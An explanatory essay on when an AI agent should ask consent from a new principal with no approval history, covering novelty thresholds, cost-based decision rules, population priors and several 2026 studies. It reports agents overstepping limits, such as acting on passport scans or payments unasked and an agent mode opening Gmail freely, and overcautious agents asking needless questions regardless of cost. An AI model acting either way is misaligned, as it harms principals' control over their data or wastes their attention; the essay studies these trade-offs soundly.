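# When an AI agent should ask for consent from a person whose approvals it has not yet seen

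## Why a consent trigger fails when there is no approval history

An AI agent is a computer system, built around a language model, that uses software tools to do things such as read files, fill in forms, send messages and spend money. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose consent it needs. Principals delegate a task because they want to stop attending to it, so an agent that asked about every step would be of little use, but one that never asked would eventually do something they object to. Designers therefore give the agent a consent trigger, a rule for when it should stop and ask before acting.

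A consent trigger can be based on the principal's approval history, the record of what that principal has allowed and refused. With a long enough record, the agent can form an individual baseline, an estimate of what the principal would allow, and ask only about acts that fall outside it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop of thirty specialists in Valencia, describes this as a practical direction, in which the agent learns what the user wants and asks only when it departs from its expected path. The paper leaves open where the threshold for asking should lie. The proposal also depends on the agent already having learned what the user wants, which it has not done during the cold start, the time before the history is long enough to support an individual baseline.

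### A trip booked on the first day

Suppose a woman installs an assistant in the morning and, as its first task, asks it to book a three-day trip to a conference abroad. The assistant finds a flight and a hotel. To continue, it could read her calendar to check the dates, pay the hotel a 150-euro deposit from a stored card, and send a scan of her passport to the booking site. It is technically able to do all three, but she has asked only for the trip and hasn't mentioned any of these steps.

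Her request surely implies some permission, but people differ a good deal over how much. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, had 205 people in the United States train an imaginary assistant by deciding which of their data it could share with which tools. The standard deviation of the answers was 0.485 for passport documents, 0.482 for payment details, and 0.125 for music listening history, where nearly everyone agreed. If yes counts as one and no as zero, the largest possible value is 0.5, which means an even split.

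A single rule for all users works badly when they disagree about what an agent may share. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a developer who blocks an agent from sending passport details to anyone except recognised airlines. The rule fails both customers who want a specialist travel service to have those details and customers who want nobody to have them.

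### How the trigger works for an established principal

When a principal has an approval history, the agent can compare a proposed act with past approvals and ask for consent when the act is too unlike them. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) develops a full version of such a rule for agents that learn a task from a human teacher, and tests it in a driving simulator. The teacher demonstrates the right action, whereas a principal only says yes or no, but the agent can compare new cases with past ones in the same way.

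The agent describes each act as a list of numbers, such as the amount of a payment or the sensitivity of a document. Write x for the proposed act and x₁, …, xₙ for the acts the principal has approved. The novelty of x is its distance to the nearest of them:

d(x) = the smallest of the distances from x to x₁, …, xₙ

The agent goes ahead if d(x) is below a threshold τ, and otherwise asks. Chernova and Veloso also compute τ from the record. They average the distance from each stored example to its nearest neighbour and multiply by three.

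In an invented example where each act is represented by one number, a principal has approved hotel deposits of 80, 120, 150 and 200 euros. The distances from each deposit to its nearest neighbour are 40, 30, 30 and 50, so the average is 37.5, and τ is 112.5. A new deposit of 230 euros is 30 from the nearest approval, which is below τ, so the agent pays it. For a deposit of 650 euros, the agent asks for consent because the distance is 450, which is above τ.

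Distance alone misses some doubtful cases. If the principal has let an airline have her passport scan but refused it to a hotel, a car-hire firm's request may be close to both decisions and still hard to decide. Chernova and Veloso therefore add a second test, which requires the agent to be confident about which answer applies. They keep the distance test because a classifier can be confident where it has no examples. If past examples form a ring around an empty middle, many classifiers are most confident in the middle.

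Even a long approval history needs careful reading, since a yes on one occasion may not be a standing permission. In the study by Wu and colleagues, travel tasks that used cloud storage always involved documents such as passport scans. Participants said yes but wanted the assistant to ask next time in 56.3 per cent of those decisions, and chose "always share" in only 17.8 per cent. Michael and Roesner found two proposed systems that turn a user's choices during a task into lasting policy without letting the user prevent or undo the change.

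### What happens when the record is empty

On the first day the agent has no approvals (n = 0), so it can compute neither d(x), the distance to the nearest approval, nor the threshold τ, which is an average over neighbouring approvals. After one approval it can compute d(x) but still not τ, because that approval has no neighbours.

The designer must decide what the software does when the comparison is undefined. A common mathematical convention sets the minimum of an empty set to infinity. Everything then counts as novel, and the assistant asks about the calendar, the deposit, the passport and whatever comes after them. If the programmer starts the variable at zero instead, nothing counts as novel, and the assistant handles all three without asking. The principal's empty record gives the designer no basis for choosing between these two defaults.

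Chernova and Veloso's agent starts with no examples, a distance threshold of zero and a confidence threshold of infinity, so it must ask every time until it has learned something. This suits their setting, where the teacher is there to teach and the agent can pause for as long as it needs to. But a person who has asked an agent to make a booking may well be in a meeting and unable to answer.

Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, a service that detects suspicious sign-ins to company accounts, can raise an alert when someone signs in from a location, device or browser that is unfamiliar for that user. Microsoft turns this detection off for new users during a "learning mode" of at least five days, and a user can return to that mode after a long period of inactivity. This is reasonable for sign-ins, because an alert on every new employee's first morning wouldn't help an administrator, and other detections,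 such as the one for malicious network addresses, don't depend on the user's history. An AI assistant that turned off its consent trigger for new users in the same way might send a passport scan with no other check in place.

Commercial agents show the same two extremes, and some stay there however long the approval history grows. Michael and Roesner tried five of these agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permission, and they found no way to grant approval in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set any permissions for the browser, and the agent opened Gmail freely.

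### The two errors

An assistant that treats everything as novel asks needless questions, which are requests for consent that the principal would have granted without hesitation. One that treats nothing as novel commits unapproved acts, which are acts the principal would have refused if asked. If the woman with the conference trip cares what is done with her passport but not her calendar, the first assistant asks a needless question about the calendar, and the second does something with the passport that she would have refused.

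When an agent asks a needless question, the principal's quick yes appears in the record. But she has to notice an unapproved act herself, because the agent never asked and the record contains no answer.

Reducing unapproved acts tends to increase needless questions, and vice versa, because a single threshold governs both. An agent might estimate the probability that the principal would approve each act, and ask whenever the estimate falls below a threshold. If the threshold rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the agent also asks about acts with estimates between those figures. This prevents some unapproved acts, but the other acts in that range were harmless, and many of the questions about them are needless. How far to raise the threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Needless questions do extra harm through habituation, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing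 many.

Results from Wu and colleagues illustrate how many more questions an agent may have to ask to make fewer errors. They trained a model to predict their participants' decisions, using only the firm ones ("always share" and "never share"). When the model decided every request, it was right 85.1 per cent of the time. With a strict confidence threshold, its accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent, but it decided only 25.9 per cent of requests and left the rest to the user. Participants had refused about 31 per cent of requests. Even if all those refusals were among the requests left to the user, about 43 in every 100 requests would still have become questions to somebody whose answer was "always share".

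Knowing more about the principal reduces both errors. With the participant's full history, the model shared data in 15.2 per cent of the cases where the participant had refused, and withheld it in 14.8 per cent of the cases where they had given permission. An agent that asks whenever this model withholds would ask needlessly in the second set of cases. With no history, only the participant's demographics and stated attitudes, these error rates were 30.6 and 34.3 per cent. Overall accuracy without history was 66.9 per cent, slightly worse than the 69.3 per cent that a rule of sharing everything would have scored on the same data. That rule would have overridden every refusal, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether an agent asks at the right moments. The participants were answering about an imaginary assistant, and people may decide differently when an agent is handling their real passport.

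### Three kinds of cold start

The approval records of many people form a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each kind of act. Wu and colleagues arrange their data this way for collaborative filtering, a technique from recommendation systems that fills the blanks in one person's row using the rows of people who gave similar answers. A history can be missing from the grid in three ways.

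A new principal, such as the woman on her first day, has no approval history. Other people's data can still help her assistant, because thousands of them may already have decided about calendars, deposits and passport scans. How much it helps depends on how far those people agree. Their answers are a fair guide to whether she minds sharing what music she listens to, but a poor guide when it comes to her passport.

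An assistant may have a record of someone's approvals in some domains but none in a new one. Suppose she has used it for a year to run her diary and book her travel, and now asks it for the first time to deal with her bank. Other people's data can help here too, probably more than on the first day, because her existing answers show whom she resembles. Her own answers from other domains can also help. Wu and colleagues found that for 46.3 per cent of participants, the share of requests they allowed hardly varied between domains (a standard deviation below 0.1). Others varied a great deal. One participant mostly agreed to share data for travel, health and smart-home tasks but mostly refused for finance, shopping and social life, and the model predicted that person's decisions correctly 49 per cent of the time, about the same as chance.

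The remaining case is an empty column, a kind of action that nobody has yet approved or refused. Suppose an airline launches a service this week that lets an agent enrol a traveller's face so that she can board without showing documents. There are no earlier answers about this action to predict from, whether the principal is new or has used the assistant for ten years. Wu and colleagues state that collaborative filtering alone cannot make predictions about data it has not seen. They get round this by showing a language model the user's earlier decisions and having it judge the new request from its description. The model is then reasoning by analogy, and the analogy may be wrong, because a face scan resembles a passport photograph in some respects and a fingerprint in others.

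Agents are likely to often face kinds of action that nobody has yet approved or refused. Wu and colleagues note that earlier work on voice assistants managed permissions for only 15 types of data, while their own questions covered 142 types across 21 tools. Other people's records can help with a new kind of action only after some people have answered for themselves.

### Four substitutes for a history

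Designers can use four substitutes for the missing approval history. A population prior is a starting estimate of the new principal's answers, based on the answers of all principals. A peer group, an idea borrowed from fraud scoring, bases that estimate only on principals who resemble the new one. During an initial default-deny period, the agent takes no action in a given class without explicit approval. The agent can also ask the new principal an onboarding question, before any action is pending, to learn what it may do without asking. For instance, when she installs the assistant, it could ask whether it may send identity documents to the companies she books with.

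## The rule for asking, and why early questions are worth more

All four substitutes help the agent estimate how likely a new principal is to approve an act. To decide whether to ask, the agent also needs to know how bad each possible mistake would be for her.

### The costs of acting, asking and doing nothing

Write p for the probability that the principal would approve the act. Let L be her loss from an unapproved act, B her benefit from an approved one, and c the cost to her of answering a question. The numbers below take the trouble of one ordinary question as the unit, so c = 1. The agent can then compare three options by how much each is expected to cost her, relative to an agent that already knew her answer:

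- Acting without asking costs (1 − p)L, because she would have refused with probability 1 − p.
- Asking costs c, since her answer then tells the agent what to do.
- Doing nothing costs pB, because she wanted the act done with probability p.

The agent picks the cheapest. Acting is at least as cheap as asking when (1 − p)L is no more than c, which means

p ≥ 1 − c/L

Suppose the woman with the conference trip would mind an unwanted hotel deposit 20 times as much as a question, and an unwanted use of her passport scan 200 times as much. The agent then needs a p of at least 0.95 to pay the deposit without asking, and at least 0.995 to send the scan. Suppose it estimates 0.97 for both. If the harm of a question counts as 1, the expected harm of acting without asking is 0.6 for the deposit and 6 for the scan, so the agent should pay the deposit and ask about the scan.

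Even past the threshold, the agent shouldn't act if the benefit is too small. Say the assistant could also prepay for a hotel breakfast, with L again at 20 but B only 0.5. At p = 0.96, the expected loss is 0.8 from prepaying, 1 from asking and 0.48 from doing nothing, so the agent should do nothing. An act whose benefit is smaller than c is never worth asking about.

*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on voice assistants, derives a threshold of the same form from Chow's reject rule, under which a classifier declines to answer when its confidence is too low for the losses involved. It also covers questions that may not settle the matter. If the principal replies with probability q, and the agent otherwise does nothing, the expected loss from asking is c + (1 − q)pB. With L = 20, B = 10 and an even chance of a reply, the threshold for acting falls from 0.95 to 0.76. So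 the harder she is to reach, the more the agent should do without asking. That may be reasonable for a room that the hotel will release at six o'clock. If the booking can wait until her meeting ends, the loss from an hour's delay is much less than B, and there is little reason to act without asking.

### What a question is worth

If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice has an expected loss equal to the smaller of (1 − p)L and pB. A truthful answer removes that loss, and the amount removed is the value of information, the most a decision-maker should give up to learn something before choosing. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the concept to AI agents, citing Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966).

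With L = 20 and B = 10, an answer is worth most at p = 2/3, where it saves 6.7. At p = 0.5, where the agent is least sure what she would say, it saves only 5. An agent that asks whenever it is uncertain will therefore ask some of the wrong questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that choosing questions to reduce uncertainty is a special case of the value-of-information rule, in which the designer has replaced the task's rewards with a reward for certainty. An agent that chooses questions this way would rather ask about a trivial act at p = 0.5 than about a ruinous one at p = 0.99.

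A fixed cutoff on p has a similar fault. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a cutoff based only on the probability that a user needs help is not optimal in general, because other features of the act vary too. A cutoff of 95 per cent for every act would suit the deposit, but it would also let the agent send passport scans without asking, when the expected harm of sending each one could be up to ten times that of asking a question.

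### When the same request comes back

The agent rarely knows p exactly, but for a single act this doesn't matter. The expected loss, (1 − p)L, is linear in p, so it depends only on the average of p's possible values. One agent may believe that the principal approves such acts 96 per cent of the time, while another believes there is a 96 per cent chance that she always approves them and a 4 per cent chance that she never does. Both face the same expected loss and should make the same choice.

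An agent should choose differently if the request will recur. Suppose a request recurs ten times, with L = 20 and c = 1. Of all principals, 96 per cent always approve it and 4 per cent never do, and the agent can't tell which kind it is working for. Suppose also that the agent learns nothing from silence, because a principal who would have refused either doesn't notice the act or doesn't complain.

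An agent following the one-decision rule acts because 0.96 exceeds 0.95, at an expected loss of 0.8. It learns nothing from acting, so it does the same at each later request, and the expected loss over ten requests is 8. Of every hundred principals, 96 lose nothing and four lose 200 each. If the agent instead asks at the first request, the loss is 1 and it knows what to do for the other nine.

| Strategy over ten requests | 96% of principals always approve, 4% never do | Every principal approves 96% of the time, at random |
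|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 8 | 8 |
| Ask at the first request only | 1 | 8.2 |
| Ask every time | 10 | 10 |

In the right-hand column, an answer doesn't help the agent predict the answer to the next request. Asking prevents an expected loss of 0.8 on the day but causes a loss of 1, so the agent does better if it never asks. The average p is the same in both columns, so the early question's value comes from principals differing from each other while each stays consistent.

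When one answer settles all n remaining requests, asking prevents an expected loss of n(1 − p)L, and the threshold for going ahead without asking rises to 1 − c/(nL). For ten requests with a loss of 20 each, the threshold is 0.995, the same as for a single act with a loss of 200. In the example, an answer is worth 8 before the first request, 4 when five remain, and 0.8 before the last, when asking is no longer worth the trouble.

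The agent doesn't need to know in advance how many requests there will be. If each request has a fixed chance of being followed by another, asking is worthwhile in this example when that chance is above one in five.

The answer must cover the later requests, though. In *Proactive Service Agents*, the agent keeps a ledger of permissions and changes it only when an answer contains a verified permission. "Yes, this once" would settle only the current request, and many of the approvals that Wu and colleagues collected were of that kind. The agent should therefore ask whether it may do this sort of thing from now on.

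The assumption about silence also matters a good deal. If principals who object always noticed and complained at once, an agent that never asked would make one mistake with each of them and then stop. Its expected loss would be 0.8, slightly less than the loss from asking a question. If they caught only half of the unapproved acts, it would make about two mistakes with each, for an expected loss of 1.6. Asking first has the lower expected loss unless they catch more than about four in five unapproved acts. An assistant that shows people plainly what it has done could therefore ask fewer questions, at least about acts they can reverse.

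### Where the assumptions fail

An agent that has never seen a principal's approvals usually doesn't know how much she would lose from an unapproved act or how much a question would burden her. The relevant L is the average loss among people who would refuse, because people who would approve lose nothing when the agent acts without asking. If half of those who would refuse would lose 20 and half would lose 200, the average is 110 and the threshold for a single act is about 0.991. A designer who assumed 20 for everybody would let the agent act far too freely. The burden of a question also varies between people and over the day.

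The loss can also extend beyond the act itself. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) presented 30 people with scenarios in which an assistant sometimes went further on its own than they wanted. Participants' trust fell sharply after a single overstep, even when the outcome was correct, and didn't necessarily recover when the assistant returned to behaving as they preferred. L should therefore include the help the principal turns down afterwards. This part of the loss is probably largest at the start, when she has the most tasks still to delegate.

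The rule treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than one question, but some losses are irreversible, and a principal whose passport scan has reached a fraudster may not accept that reasoning. An agent can still send the scan after asking, but it can't take the scan back once sent. Setting L very high will make the agent ask, provided the principal answers reliably. She may answer wrongly or without thinking, and *CAPTURE* (2026) allows for wrong answers by adding their probability to the cost of asking. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that when a check is fallible and the stakes are high enough, no confirmation would make acting worthwhile, so the agent should abstain without checking. By that argument, an agent should rule out some acts without asking the principal about them.

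Each question also burdens the person more than the one before. Suppose the first question of the day has a burden of 1, the second 2, and so on. For an act with L = 20, the threshold is 0.95 at the first question, 0.75 at the fifth and 0.5 at the tenth. An agent that expects to ask four more questions should count the first as a burden of 5, because asking it adds 1 to the burden of each of the others. Early questions are worth more only if the agent uses them for requests that will recur or could do serious harm. A question about the calendar may use up attention that the person needs for a question about the passport.

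Several agents may need answers from the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each agent can search old records for what it needs, work on other parts of its task, or submit a question. The paper proves that no rule that considers each task separately is optimal, because one agent's question delays another's. Its proposed policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, the policy's cost was on average 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask, though the simulation assumes that the agents know all the relevant probabilities.

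In the model, an agent with other work to do can also benefit from asking early, because the person can answer while it works. The conference assistant could ask about the passport first and compare flights while it waits. Searching old records instead of asking is unlikely to help much on her first day, when there are few of them.

### How often to stop during a long task

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies how often an agent should pause so that its user can check its work. It covers whether the agent did each step correctly, rather than whether it had permission, but the trade-off is much the same.

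The researchers began by watching eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Someone who found a wrong result would usually go through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while it redid the rest. The researchers based their model on how long each of these stages takes.

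In the model, the agent has a certain probability of getting each step right, and after one error everything that follows is wrong too. If the user last verified the work after step i and will next check it after step j, the expected time from i to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = time to confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + the sum, over every step m from i+1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [time to inspect steps i+1 to m + time to correct m + time to redo steps m to j + V(m − 1)]

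Here V(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end, given the best choice of later checks. A program works backwards from the last step and finds the best next check from each point. Most of the benefit comes from redoing fewer steps. In the study's shopping task, each step took the agent 20 seconds to redo, so after an error in the first of eight steps, the agent spends 160 seconds redoing steps if the user finds the error at the end, and 40 if she finds it after the second step.

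In the main experiment, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. They did every task both with the model's intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced average completion time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5 per cent, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38 per cent less time because they had fewer steps to consider.

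The benefit depended heavily on where the error was. Intermediate checks cut the time taken by about 29 per cent when the agent went wrong early and about 2 per cent when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it went wrong late. The researchers planted an error in six of every participant's seven trials, whereas their own accuracy figures imply that an agent like this would complete about a third of its runs without an error. Intermediate checks save nothing in those runs, so the results probably overstate their benefit. However, first errors in real runs would tend to come early, where checks help most.

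The model includes only time, so a mistake counts only as the time needed to find it and redo the work. That works for a wrong item in a shopping cart, but sending a passport scan can't be undone, so the agent has to check for permission first. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems might require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. They also suggest starting with cautious estimates of the agent's accuracy, so that checks are frequent at first and become rarer as the agent proves accurate. One participant said much the same about supervising a new employee. The experiment kept accuracy fixed within each task, so it didn't test this gradual approach.

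### Tests of agents that weigh the price of a question

Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information rule on two language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model estimated the probability of each thing the user might want, predicted how the user would answer possible questions, and asked one only if the expected improvement exceeded a stated price. One test combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. The researchers compared the rule with alternatives such as a fixed number of questions, or asking until the model's confidence reached a set level, and searched for the best setting of each alternative at each price. Gemini scored as follows, after paying for its questions:

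| Price per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The researchers report that the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of the 20 conditions they tested. They also write that it correctly stops asking when the penalty for each question becomes very high, but at a penalty of 0.20 it did worse than never asking. With accurate probabilities, an agent that asks only when a question's expected benefit exceeds its penalty should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, so Gemini probably overestimated the value of the answers. The models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, and an agent with a new principal is also likely to have poor estimates. The rule applied the same penalty to every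 question, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification.

Models may also ignore the penalty for asking altogether. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person, who is right 80 per cent of the time. The penalty is 10 for a wrong repair and 3 for a question. With these penalties, the robot should ask if its diagnosis has less than a 59 per cent chance of being right. If the penalty for a question rises to 6, that threshold falls to 24 per cent, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

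Pathak and Krishna told six open vision-language models the penalties involved and varied the penalty for asking a question from 1 to 10. None of the models adjusted to it properly. Three always asked, whatever the penalty, while Llama 3.2 asked in only 19 to 29 per cent of cases, even when the penalty was low and asking was the better choice. Giving a model the threshold didn't reliably help either. Cosmos-Reason2 always reported 100 per cent confidence, so it seldom asked under the rule. These were small models, and the experiment doesn't show how larger ones would behave. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and stated penalties instead of the model's confidence. For consent, a designer could estimate p from actual approvals and compare (1 − p)L with c in ordinary code outside the model.

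## Starting from what most people approve

If 70 of every 100 earlier users let the assistant pay a hotel deposit, it can start with a population prior of 0.7 that a new user will approve, and update that estimate as she answers for herself. How far one answer should move the estimate depends on how much users differ from one another, which the 70 per cent figure doesn't show.

### Correcting the prior with each answer

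Suppose each principal approves a given kind of request at her own fixed rate θ. The agent doesn't know a new principal's θ, but it can describe how θ varies across principals with a beta distribution, a standard distribution for values between 0 and 1. It has two positive parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the larger a + b is, the more tightly principals cluster around the mean.

To update the curve, the agent adds 1 to a for each approval and 1 to b for each refusal. Once a principal has approved s of n requests, the estimate for the next one is

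p = (a + s)/(a + b + n)

The prior therefore works like a stock of a + b imaginary answers that the agent counts alongside the real ones. The estimate is also a weighted average of the principal's own approval rate, s/n, and the prior mean. The weight on her own answers is

w = n/(n + a + b)

This weight is zero on the first day and reaches one half when she has given a + b answers. Two priors with the same mean can therefore react very differently to her first answer:

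| | Beta(7, 3) | Beta(0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before any answer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weight on her own answers after one | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Estimate after one approval | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Estimate after one refusal | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Under Beta(7, 3), about 86 per cent of principals have an approval rate between 0.5 and 0.9. They are much alike, so a single refusal probably reflects the particular occasion. Under Beta(0.7, 0.3), about half of principals approve either more than nine times in ten or less than one time in ten, so a refusal is good evidence that the principal nearly always refuses. The agent learns most from one answer when each person is fairly consistent but people differ widely from one another. This is why an early question was worth so much in the example of the ten recurring requests.

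A designer can't learn a + b from a survey that asks each person each question only once, because Beta(7, 3) and Beta(0.7, 0.3) both give 70 approvals in every 100 first answers. The survey has to include people who answered the same kind of request at least twice. For a prior with mean μ, the share of pairs of answers from the same person that contain one yes and one no is 2μ(1 − μ)(a + b)/(a + b + 1), which is 38 per cent under Beta(7, 3) and 21 per cent under Beta(0.7, 0.3).

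The mean is easier to estimate, though high-stakes actions still need a fairly large pool of people. Suppose the designer starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every average approval rate as equally likely, and then asks each person in the pool one question. If nobody refuses, 18 approvals bring the estimate to 0.95, the threshold for paying the hotel deposit without asking. The passport scan has a threshold of 0.995, which takes 198 approvals, or 398 people if one of them refuses.

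*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) studies the same problem for consumer choices, such as which train or car to pick. For earlier users' records to give a valid prior, it requires that those users' preferences come from the same population as the new user's and that they did a comparable task. Where no such records exist, it uses a language model's estimate of what a typical user would want. Across seven datasets, this was about as useful as a prior fitted to a survey of 6 to 40 people. The language model was much worse at estimating how much people vary, and its ranges had to be widened about 16-fold. If the same holds for permissions, a language model might supply a tolerable mean but a value of a + b that is far too large, and an agent that started from that prior would be slow to notice that its principal is unlike the majority.

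### What Wu and colleagues asked and built

Wu and colleagues recruited their 205 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and discarded two for invalid responses. Each participant made permission decisions for 20 of 65 vignettes, short invented scenarios covering eight domains: entertainment, health and fitness, smart homes, travel, shopping, work, social life and finance. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySIM*, quote one in which the user asks for a workout plan and the assistant wants to read the user's gender from a fitness tracker. In five of each participant's 20 vignettes, the researchers included data that the task didn't need.

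Participants could answer "yes, always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "no, never share". When the task needed the data, they chose "always share" 33.8 per cent of the time and "never share" 10.7 per cent. They therefore chose to be asked again more than half of the time.

For the prediction experiment, Wu and colleagues dropped those one-occasion answers, along with anyone who had given firm answers in fewer than five vignettes. This left 7,563 decisions by 181 people, of which 5,244 were approvals and 2,319 were refusals. The exclusion matters for a consent trigger because someone who says "yes, but ask me next time" has told the agent to ask again, and Wu and colleagues neither trained nor tested the models on such answers.

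The researchers compared three models. The individual model, OpenAI's language model o3-mini, used only the participant's own record. It received a short profile of the participant and a list of their past decisions, then predicted the next decision and reported its confidence.

The collaborative-filtering model learned from all participants' decisions. It used LightGCN, which builds a network linking each participant to the requests they have decided on and gives every participant and request a list of numbers. LightGCN computes these numbers by repeatedly averaging over neighbours in the network, so people who decided alike end up with similar numbers. It then multiplies each of a participant's numbers by the matching number for a request, adds up the products, and predicts approval if the total is high enough. A new principal has no links in the network, so LightGCN has no neighbours to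 average over.

The hybrid model gave the language model some of the collaborative filter's predictions as extra examples. It used only the most confident ones, covering 35 per cent of requests, because accuracy fell when the researchers included them all.

With the participants' full records, the individual model was right 84.4 per cent of the time, the collaborative filter 83.3 per cent and the hybrid 85.1 per cent. Adding other people's answers to the participant's own record raised accuracy by 0.7 of a percentage point, which is no more than the variation between test runs. This is roughly what the beta formula predicts, because each participant had supplied about 33 training decisions on average, and with a + b = 10 the prior would by then have less than a quarter of the weight.

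Under a strict confidence threshold, the collaborative filter alone made predictions for 27.3 per cent of requests and was right on 95.8 per cent of them. The hybrid did slightly worse, with 94.4 per cent accuracy on 25.9 per cent of requests. But the researchers tested both models on new questions from participants whose other answers they had used in training, so neither figure measures accuracy for a person whose approvals the model has not yet seen.

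### Before the first approval

Wu and colleagues also ran the hybrid with less of each participant's history, and with none. The table also includes a rule of sharing everything. The last column gives the largest loss L at which the decision rule favours acting over asking, with p set to the share of a model's approvals that were right.

| Basis for the decision | Accuracy | Refusals overridden | Model's approvals that were right | Largest L at which acting beats asking |
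|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 69.3% | 100% | 69.3% | 3.3 |
| No history | 66.9% | 30.6% | 83.0% | 5.9 |
| 1–4 queries | 77.7% | 25.4% | 87.6% | 8.1 |
| Full history (4–16 queries) | 85.1% | 15.2% | 92.8% | 13.9 |

The no-history model was less accurate than sharing everything, but it was still of some use, because when it shared data, the participant had approved 83 per cent of the time. That would be reliable enough for a request where a mistake is no worse than asking about six questions, but not nearly enough for the hotel deposit, with a loss of 20, or the passport scan, with a loss of 200. Even the full-history model is not reliable enough on average for the deposit, although some of its predictions would be much safer than others.

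A little history quickly reduced both errors, but not equally. After one to four queries, the model withheld data that participants were willing to share in 20.9 per cent of cases, down from 34.3 per cent. It overrode refusals in 25.4 per cent of cases, down only from 30.6 per cent. One to four queries is more history than it sounds, because one query usually involved several pieces of data. A quarter of the average training record is about eight decisions.

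A population prior would use other people's answers to the same request. For the no-history result, the language model used the participant's age range, education and gender, and their self-reported use of AI, trust in it and the importance they gave to privacy, so the result isn't really a test of a population prior.

Flemings and Annavaram come closer to such a test. For 200 of the same participants, they predicted that each answer would be the most common one given to that question. This was right 54.0 per cent of the time, counting all four possible answers separately. The most common answer was calculated with the participant's own answer included, but this probably made little difference because some 60 people answered a typical question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a participant's attitudes and experience but nobody's answers, was right 42.7 per cent of the time. The most common answer is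 therefore some guide to a stranger's answer, but it was wrong nearly half the time, and many of those errors must have been mix-ups between "always share" and "yes, but ask me next time".

Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, used the same data to predict the decisions of 51 people who were not in the training data. The models had 19 background features for each person. They measured how often a model scored a randomly chosen "always share" answer above a randomly chosen answer of another kind. The five methods did this between 52 and 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The comparison didn't include the plain approval rate for each request, so it is hard to tell how much of even the best result came from knowing about the person.

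### Where the majority is a good guide

A population prior works well for a new principal when people agree, as they do about music listening history. If the standard deviation of 0.125 in Wu and colleagues' study describes plain yes-or-no answers, about 98 per cent of people gave the same answer. An agent with p = 0.98 can go ahead without asking unless the loss from a mistake is more than about 50 times the trouble of a question. Few people would mind that much if an assistant saw which songs they play.

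People split almost evenly over account credentials, with a standard deviation of 0.498, and about 62 to 38 over passport documents. Even if the 62 per cent are the ones who approve, the agent should ask about a passport unless a mistake would be less than 2.6 times as bad as asking a question. Collecting more answers from other people wouldn't help, because people disagree with one another.

The hybrid model followed the same pattern, even though it had access to each participant's history. It was always right about fitness goals and hobbies, but right only 71.4 per cent of the time about driving licence numbers and 59.1 per cent about payment details. Its mistakes with payment details were mostly withholding them, which it did in 87.5 per cent of the cases where the participant had said "always share". But it overrode 28.6 per cent of refusals to share employment details.

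The designer also has to decide what counts as the same kind of request. In the travel domain, 77 per cent of firm answers were approvals, but for travel documents kept in cloud storage the figure was 52 per cent. With a single prior for travel, the agent would too often act on documents without asking and too often ask about calendars. Narrower categories fix this but leave fewer answers in each. One compromise is to start each narrow category at the domain's approval rate and adjust it using the answers in that category, just as a principal's own answers are used to adjust the population prior.

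### Why a good average can hide a bad rate for one person

An estimate is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 95 per cent happen 95 per cent of the time. A designer can check this on pooled records, but the check reveals little about any one principal. Suppose that of 100 principals, 90 always approve a certain request and ten approve it half the time. An agent that gives all of them p = 0.95 is perfectly calibrated. If acting without approval causes a loss of 20 and asking causes a loss of 1, the agent is just at the threshold for acting without asking, because acting also causes an average loss of 1 per request. That average combines no loss for the 90 principals who always approve with a loss of 10 per request for the other ten, which is ten times the loss from asking.

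Conformal prediction, a statistical method for limiting error rates, has the same difficulty. Suppose the designer has 199 past refusals and the agent's estimate of p for each. The designer sets the threshold at the 190th smallest estimate, so the agent would have gone ahead without asking in nine of the 199 cases. If the next refusal comes from the same source as the others, its estimate is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the new ranking, and the chance that it is above the threshold is at most 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. The method is attractive because this limit holds however poor the estimates are.

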